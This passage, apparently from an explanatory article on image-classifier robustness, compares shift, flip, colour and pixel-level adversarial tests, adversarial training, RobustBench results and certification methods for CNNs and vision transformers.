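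*Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) modifies the other end of the network. The last layers of VGG-16 have separate weights for each position in the final maps. The paper inserts global average pooling, similar to the global pooling in Dudar and Semenov's mirror-invariant networks. It tests the networks on 10,000 photographs from 160 ImageNet classes, with shifts of up to 50 pixels in each direction. On average, a shift lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points in the original network and by 5 in the most stable variant. Both had an average accuracy of about 64%.

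The change didn't help with rotation or scaling. For rotations of up to 20 degrees, the original VGG-16 and a pooled variant that also preserves the spatial layout of the features held up best of the four networks. Scaling hurt all four similarly. This is as expected, because averaging over positions doesn't change the angle or size of the edges a filter responds to.

Some sensitivity to shifts remained too. In a small MNIST network with the same kind of pooling, accuracy peaked when the shift was a multiple of the pooling width and dipped in between, as expected from aliasing. ResNet50 ends in global average pooling, yet it changed its label in 6 to 29% of cases in the one-pixel test. Pooling at the end therefore can't remove the sensitivity to shifts that subsampling causes in earlier layers.

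### Random and worst-case shifts in newer networks

Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, repeated the shift test on newer networks, with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They took crops of 224 by 224 pixels from pictures of 256 by 256, so that a shift removes a strip at one edge and brings in new pixels at the other, as turning a camera slightly would. For each network, they measured how often a random shift changes the label and how often at least one of the allowed shifts does:

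| Network | One pixel, random | One pixel, worst | Nine pixels, random | Nine pixels, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 8.4% | 30.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 5.7% | 3.7% | 14.4% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 4.1% | 15.8% |
| Alias-free CNN | 1.0% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 12.3% |

DINOv2 is a vision transformer trained without labels on a very large set of images. DINOv2 and ConvNeXt-L are less than half as sensitive to one-pixel shifts as ResNet50, but neither is invariant. The alias-free CNN is exactly invariant to circular shifts, and its remaining label changes come from the new pixels at the image's edge. In every row, the worst shift changes the label about 2.5 to 4 times as often as a random one.

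The networks' internal responses are less stable than the labels they predict. For about 38% of the photographs, some one-pixel shift changed which other photograph of the same class was the closest match, judged by DINOv2's responses. This matters when engineers use those responses for tasks other than classification.

Shifman and Weiss propose a remedy that needs no retraining. A program scores every smaller crop of the picture with a fixed formula and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the network. After a one-pixel shift, the same crop is usually still in the frame and still scores highest, so the network receives exactly the same pixels. The formula doesn't have to find the object, and even a random one works. For DINOv2, this cut the worst-case rate for one-pixel shifts from 6.6% to about 1.3%, but it also lowered accuracy from 84.1% to about 82.5%.

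*Alias-Free ViT* (2025) compares random and worst-case circular shifts in a small vision transformer. The baseline classified 70.4% of the ImageNet test photographs correctly and kept the same label after 83.7% of random whole-pixel shifts, but only 50.9% of the photographs stayed correct under every shift in a grid. A version designed to prevent aliasing kept the same label after 99.2% of random shifts, and its accuracy fell only from 70.5% to 69.9% when it had to be correct under every shift in the grid. Whole-pixel shifts did not reduce the accuracy of another version, which selects its samples adaptively, but shifts in half-pixel steps reduced it from 68.4% to 62.9%.

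## How these tests compare with formal adversarial evaluation

A search over rotations and shifts adjusts three numbers. In the most common formal evaluation, the search can adjust every pixel separately, but only by a few grey levels. The result is again worst-case accuracy over a set of perturbations, but this set is far too large to test every perturbation in it.

### A ball around each photograph

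The usual perturbation set contains every picture in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a limit ε (epsilon). With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, a picture x' belongs to the set around x if

```
|x'_i - x_i| ≤ ε    for every pixel value i
```

Evaluators usually set ε to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, so each pixel value may rise or fall by up to eight grey levels for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. Researchers call the set of allowed images a ball, although it is a cube under this measure of distance. Changes this small rarely affect what a person sees, so the original label stays correct throughout the ball.

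Such small changes can still change the label because their effects add up over many pixel values. Suppose that a linear classifier's cat logit leads its dog logit by 0.5, and that this lead is a weighted sum of pixel values with every weight either 0.001 or -0.001. An attacker lowers each pixel value that has a positive weight by ε and raises the rest by ε. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with ε = 4/255 the lead falls by 150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255, or about 2.4, and the label changes. If the attacker instead chose up or down at random for each value, most of the effects would cancel, and the lead would typically move by only √150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255, or about 0.006, which is 388 times smaller.

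### Searching the ball

In a linear classifier, this recipe finds the worst picture in one step. In a CNN, the effect of each pixel changes as the picture changes, so projected gradient descent (PGD) recalculates it repeatedly:

1. Start at the photograph or at a random point in its ball.
2. Calculate, for every pixel value, whether raising it would increase or decrease the network's loss for the correct label.
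3. Move every value by a small fixed step in the direction that increases the loss.
4. If a value has left its allowed range, return it to the nearest limit. Then go back to step 2.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attacks CIFAR-10 images with ε at eight grey levels and steps of two. A pixel value of 100 might go to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and then stay at 108 because it has reached the limit. One of the paper's networks classified 83.7% of the unchanged images correctly. Its accuracy was 52.0% under the one-step attack FGSM, 46.7% under ten steps of PGD and 45.9% under forty. The network and the limit on pixel changes were the same for all three attacks, so the differences between these three accuracies reflect only a better search.

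AutoAttack, the usual choice for published comparisons, runs four attacks and counts an image as correct only if all of them fail. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and accepts any wrong label;
- the same method aimed at particular wrong labels, with a loss that depends on ratios between differences of logits;
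- Fast Adaptive Boundary, which looks for the smallest change that produces a particular wrong label;
- Square Attack, which changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help.

Using different attacks helps avoid mistaking a network that is hard to attack for one that is robust. For example, if a network multiplies all its logits by a large number, its probabilities come so close to 0% and 100% that the ordinary loss is almost flat, leaving PGD little gradient to follow. The second attack uses ratios that this scaling doesn't change. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so misleading gradients don't affect it.

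PGD and AutoAttack give different scores even on networks without such tricks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for four ImageNet networks on the same 1,000 photographs. A ResNet-101 scored 46.5% under 100 steps of PGD and 42.2% under AutoAttack, while ConvNeXt-L scored 61.7% and 60.1%.

### Adversarial training and the leaderboard

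Both of those CNNs come from adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image with the highest loss anywhere in its ball:

```
choose weights to minimise:   average over images of  [ max over x' in the ball of  loss(x') ]
```

Nobody can calculate this maximum exactly for a large network, so the training program runs a few steps of PGD on each image and trains on the result. With ten steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

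RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks the results. On 2 April 2026, the top model for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 was WideResNet-94-16, a large CNN from 2024 trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. It scored 93.68% on unchanged images and 73.71% under attack. An adversarially trained network from 2018 scored 87.14% and 44.04%, and a CNN with standard training scored 94.78% and 0.0%.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the highest AutoAttack score on RobustBench for ImageNet at ε = 4/255 is 62.12%, from a network that scores 78.80% on unchanged photographs. The network is a transformer, Swin-L, with an added component, MeanSparse. Bunzel notes that the newest network on RobustBench dates from 2024. The leaderboard also leaves out some results, such as the 71.0% on ImageNet under AutoAttack reported in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024).

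The ImageNet leader's score may be too high. MeanSparse replaces internal responses that are close to their average with the average itself, which creates flat stretches where an attack finds no slope. On CIFAR-10, evaluators got around this by substituting a smooth approximation when they calculated the gradient. RobustBench records the result for two networks with MeanSparse, and a similar case in which researchers added a different defence, a "neural ODE" block, to a robust network:

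| Added defence | Robust accuracy without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE, on WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all three cases, the gain measured with AutoAttack becomes a loss under a stronger attack. RobustBench therefore uses AutoAttack but also invites attacks designed for particular defences. It also excludes networks whose output is random or that run an optimisation for each input, because such defences often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust.

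### Limits from above and below

An attack tries only some of the pictures in the ball, so a better attack may succeed where it fails. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. A certificate gives a lower limit because it proves that no picture in the ball around a given image changes the label.

A program can obtain a certificate by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, with the filter [-1, +1], pixel values of 0.4 and 0.9, and ε = 0.1, the left pixel can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5 and the right one from 0.8 to 1.0, so the filter's response lies between 0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3 and 1.0 - 0.3 = 0.7. The program passes such ranges through all the layers. If the lowest possible cat logit is still above the highest possible value of every other logit, the label is certain to be "cat" for every image in the ball.

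The ranges are often wider than necessary because the program treats responses as independent. Suppose two units both copy the same pixel, whose value lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Their difference is always 0, but range arithmetic gives -0.2 to 0.2. This extra width builds up from layer to layer, so a certificate can fail for an image whose classification no attack could change.

Training can keep the gap between provable accuracy and accuracy under attack small, but this lowers accuracy on unchanged images. RobustBench includes a five-layer CNN with a provable accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack. Its true worst-case accuracy lies between these figures, which differ by only 40 of the 10,000 test images. However, the network classifies just 44.73% of unchanged images correctly. For the CIFAR-10 leader, the leaderboard gives only an upper limit of 73.71%, and attacks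 alone can't show how far below it the true figure lies.

### How large the sets are

The tests in the earlier sections have much smaller perturbation sets:

| Set for each image | Numbers to adjust | How to find the worst picture | What the result gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The photograph and its mirror image | none | run the network twice | exact answer |
| Blends with one other photograph | 1 | fine grid | very close upper limit |
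| Rotation with shifts | 3 | grid | fairly close upper limit |
| Pixel ball, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | attack and certificate | upper and lower limits |
| Pixel ball, ImageNet | 150,528 | attack and certificate | upper and lower limits |

For many CNNs, an experimenter can also calculate the output exactly along the line of blends between two images. Worst-case accuracy only makes sense for blends if the experimenter stops while the first object is still the clear answer.

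The number of parameters a test varies determines how hard it is to rule out an error, but it is a much weaker guide to how hard it is to find one. A grid with ten values for each parameter needs 10 images for a blend and 1,000 for a rotation with two shifts. For the ball of small pixel changes around an ImageNet image, which has 150,528 dimensions, it would need 10^150,528. Searching that whole grid is impossible, but finding one error in the ball may be easy. PGD brings the accuracy of an ordinary network close to zero in a few steps, whereas gradient search often got stuck when it had only an angle and two shifts to adjust.

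If set B contains every version of an image that set A does, a network that labels all the versions in B correctly also labels all those in A correctly, so its worst-case accuracy can't be higher over B than over A. In the example from the first section, the network labeled 70 of 100 images correctly both before and after a horizontal flip, so its worst-case accuracy can't exceed 70% over any larger set that includes both versions. Finding this limit takes only two runs of the network per image.

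A good result provides no comparable guarantee. If the same network had labelled 80 images correctly both ways, its accuracy over any larger set would be at most 80% and could still be zero.

### The two evaluations examine different pictures

A failed flip test limits worst-case accuracy only for sets that contain the flip, and the pixel ball usually doesn't. On the line from one photograph to another, the blend at t differs from the first photograph by t(x1 - x0). If the two photographs differ by at most 0.9 in any pixel value, the blend stays in a CIFAR-10 ball as long as

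```
0.9 t ≤ 8/255,    so    t ≤ 0.035
```

Only the first 3.5% of the line between the two images lies in the ball, or 1.7% at the limit used for ImageNet. Blends in which both objects are visible all lie far outside it. Even the blends inside the ball are weak attacks, because the differences between photographs mostly don't point in the directions to which networks are most sensitive.

A mirror image is usually even further away, since a single pair of opposite pixels that differ by more than eight grey levels puts it outside the ball. If a white truck with a value of 230 is opposite dark trees at 40, the difference is 190, almost 24 times the limit. Shifting an image by one pixel can also move it outside the ball, since a pixel at the edge of the truck may change from 230 to 40.

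It follows that a network can pass a flip test completely and still fail the pixel test. Take one with built-in mirror invariance, so that f(Hz) = f(z) for every picture z, where H is the horizontal flip. If adding a pattern δ to a photograph x produces a wrong label, then

```
f(Hx + Hδ) = f(H(x + δ)) = f(x + δ)
```

The mirrored pattern thus produces the same wrong label on the mirrored photograph. The symmetry doesn't remove the error, and it gives an attacker who has found one pattern a second without further effort.

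Engstrom and colleagues also examined networks trained against pixel changes and concluded that robustness to those changes does not imply robustness to spatial changes either. The training does not encourage spatial robustness, because nearly all rotated and shifted pictures lie outside the balls the network was trained on.

### Semantic adversarial examples

A definition that includes both kinds of change has to refer to what people see. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, introduced the term "semantic adversarial example" for a transformed picture that still represents the same object but that the model misclassifies. Hosseini and Poovendran, in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, express it with two functions, Ω for human vision and F for the classifier. Given a photograph x, the task is to find a picture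 x* for which

```
Ω(x*) = Ω(x)    and    F(x*) ≠ F(x)
```

The attacker may change a photograph by any amount, as long as a person still gives it the same class. Ω can therefore include mirrored, tilted and upside-down photographs as well as pictures from the pixel ball. But nobody can write down Ω, so nobody can search the whole set or prove anything about it. Each experiment has to test a small part of the set, and the accuracy it measures is an upper limit on the worst-case accuracy over all of Ω.

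The 2017 study used negatives, in which every pixel value x becomes 1 - x. Dark areas turn light and the edges stay where they were. This affects a CNN in much the same way as mirroring. The negative of the row 0 0 1 1 is 1 1 0 0, which is also its mirror image, so the ReLU again sets the whole response of the filter [-1, 0, 1] to zero. Taking the negative reverses the sign of the response of any filter whose weights add up to zero, whatever the direction of the edge it responds to.

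Hosseini and colleagues trained CNNs on ordinary pictures of digits, CIFAR-10 objects and German traffic signs, then tested them on negatives. They also asked ten people to identify the signs:

| Viewer and pictures | Ordinary | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, MNIST digits | 99.21% | 34.65% |
| CNN with augmentation, MNIST digits | 99.25% | 12.38% |
| Smallest CNN, CIFAR-10 | 78.24% | 38.55% |
| Largest CNN, CIFAR-10 | 84.01% | 47.88% |
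| CNN, colour traffic signs | 98.54% | 12.66% |
| People, colour traffic signs | 98.48% | 97.31% |

The networks did best on CIFAR-10 negatives, although its ordinary pictures are the hardest. Hosseini and colleagues attribute this to variety in the training set. CIFAR-10 has birds and cars of many colours, so a network must learn not to rely on a particular colour, whereas signs of the same kind all look alike. The people had an advantage because they had a chart showing an example of every sign, so they could match an octagon to the only octagonal sign, even in the wrong colours.

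Hosseini and colleagues added shifted and mirrored copies to the digit network's training set, which made it much worse at classifying negative images. Repeated runs gave similar results. They conclude that the copies made the network more dependent on how ordinary digits look. Mirroring is an odd choice for digits, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the shifts. Training on simple transformations can improve a network's results on one test and worsen them on another, even when its accuracy on ordinary pictures barely changes.

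Like a flip, a negative gives only one new version of an image, whereas the colour changes used by Hosseini and Poovendran give many to search. They describe each pixel by hue (its position on the colour wheel), saturation (how vivid it is) and value (its brightness). Their attack adds one number to the hue of every pixel and another to the saturation but leaves the brightness alone, so a frog keeps its shape but may turn purple. It tries up to 1,000 random pairs of numbers per image, starting with changes to hue alone and gradually allowing larger changes in saturation.

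| Network | Ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Worst colour shift found |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Adversarially trained network | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16 trained on random colour shifts | 89.9% | 69.1% |

The first random change of hue fooled the standard VGG16 on just over 14% of the images, while the full search fooled it on nearly all. Adversarial training against pixel changes hardly helped, even though this attack adjusts only two numbers. Training on colour shifts helped a lot, but Hosseini and Poovendran expect the network to still fail on other kinds of semantic change. They tested only one adversarially trained network, an early one, and judged from sample pictures that the objects remained recognisable. The largest changes in saturation leave a picture almost grey or garish, so some might make a small, blurry CIFAR-10 object harder for people to recognise too.

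### Robust networks and human judgment

More recent robust networks also differ from people on pictures outside the ball. Reznik and colleagues used BigGAN, an image generator, to make pictures on which two robust networks confidently disagree. For each picture, they assigned the two networks different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". An optimiser then adjusted the generator's input until each network gave its own class a high probability. They made 1,008 pictures this way, using all six pairings of four networks (the two CNNs mentioned above and two transformers). Sixty people chose between the two classes, with ten people judging each picture.

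The networks matched a person's choice 48.6 to 51.3% of the time, and the majority of the other viewers matched it 85.0 to 86.8% of the time. The average for the four networks had to be about 50% whatever people answered, because when two networks choose opposite labels and a person has to pick one of them, exactly one network matches the person. No network stood out on these pictures, not even Swin-L, which scored 62.3% under AutoAttack.

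The fairer test used 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. This 14-point gap is evidence of a mismatch, but an optimiser had chosen the pictures to be difficult for robust networks, and some of the 17 may share weaknesses with the four that the optimiser targeted.

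### Certificates for rotations

A network that classifies an image correctly at every angle on a grid may still make errors between those angles. A certificate can rule out these errors by covering the whole range of angles with small balls, each centred on a rotated copy of the image. Suppose a program can prove that turning an image by up to 0.01 degrees never moves it further than some distance d. If it can also prove that the label stays the same within distance d of every copy, with copies spaced 0.02 degrees apart, then the label is the same at every angle in the range. A range from -30 to 30 degrees needs about 3,000 copies.

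TSS, a method from 2021, handles rotations roughly this way. To certify a distance around each rotated copy of the picture, it adds random noise to the copy many times, classifies every noisy version, and takes the most common label. If one label wins by a large enough margin, a theorem gives a distance within which the most common label can't change. The guarantee applies to this vote, not to the network alone, and it holds only with high probability because TSS estimates the margin from a sample.

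DeepG, from 2019, works on the original network. It divides the angles and shifts into small ranges, calculates limits on every pixel's value within each range, and passes those limits through the layers, as in the filter example above. This avoids the random votes, but the limits become looser from layer to layer, which makes DeepG hard to use on large networks.

The computation required rises steeply with the number of parameters for both approaches. If the angle and each of the two shifts needed 3,000 values, covering every combination would take 27 billion copies of each photograph. Geometric certificates are therefore most practical for sets with one or two parameters. Even then, they give a lower limit on accuracy, which may be well below the accuracy that a grid search finds.

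### Everyday changes or a deliberate opponent

An engineer building a camera system that no one is expected to attack needs to know how often it will fail under real conditions. Safety standards require the same information. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) compares the error rates of image classifiers with the failure rates that industries tolerate. The least strict aviation level for which he gives a rate allows about one failure per thousand hours. A classifier that processes ten pictures a second would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to meet it. The best published ImageNet accuracy that Bunzel lists is 91.0%. A complete system can be more reliable than its classifier, for example if it combines independent sensors, but ordinary errors are a large problem even without an attacker.

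Adversarial training usually adds to those errors. Bunzel compared 30 robust ImageNet networks with standard networks of the same architecture and found that the robust ones were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unchanged photographs. Someone who expects no attack gives up this accuracy for protection against pictures that a camera will almost never produce. Lohn also finds that accuracy tends to decline gradually as pictures become less like the training set. When it does, a curve of accuracy against the size of a shift or rotation is more useful than a single worst-case figure.

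Worst-case results can matter even when nobody is trying to fool the classifier. A camera moving slowly past an object produces many small successive shifts, so the chance that the label changes at some point may be closer to the worst-case rate. For ConvNeXt-L, the worst-case rate was about four times the rate for random shifts of up to nine pixels.

Average failure rates are a poor guide to how a network will perform against an opponent, because the opponent chooses the change. In the colour experiment, the failure rate was about one in seven on the first try and more than nine in ten after a search. The search required a way to submit pictures and see the labels, but no knowledge of the network's weights, and making a negative requires no access to the network at all.

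A worst-case search is well justified when someone has a reason to deceive the classifier, but limiting that search to the pixel ball is harder to justify. A person trying to get a banned picture past an upload filter has no reason to keep every pixel within eight grey levels of the original, because they can mirror, recolour or tilt the picture and the people who receive it will still recognise it. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can't control each pixel that a passing camera records.

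The advantage of the pixel ball is that everyone can test the same precisely defined set of images, and the original label is almost always correct for them. Researchers can therefore compare a robust accuracy of 44.04% in 2018 with 73.71% in 2024. RobustBench also lists uses for this robustness that involve no attacker, including networks that are easier to interpret and to adapt to new tasks. For a classifier that faces real attackers, a sensible evaluation would add flips, rotations and colour changes to the set. It would run those tests first because they take little compute and any failure already lowers the highest score the classifier can get.
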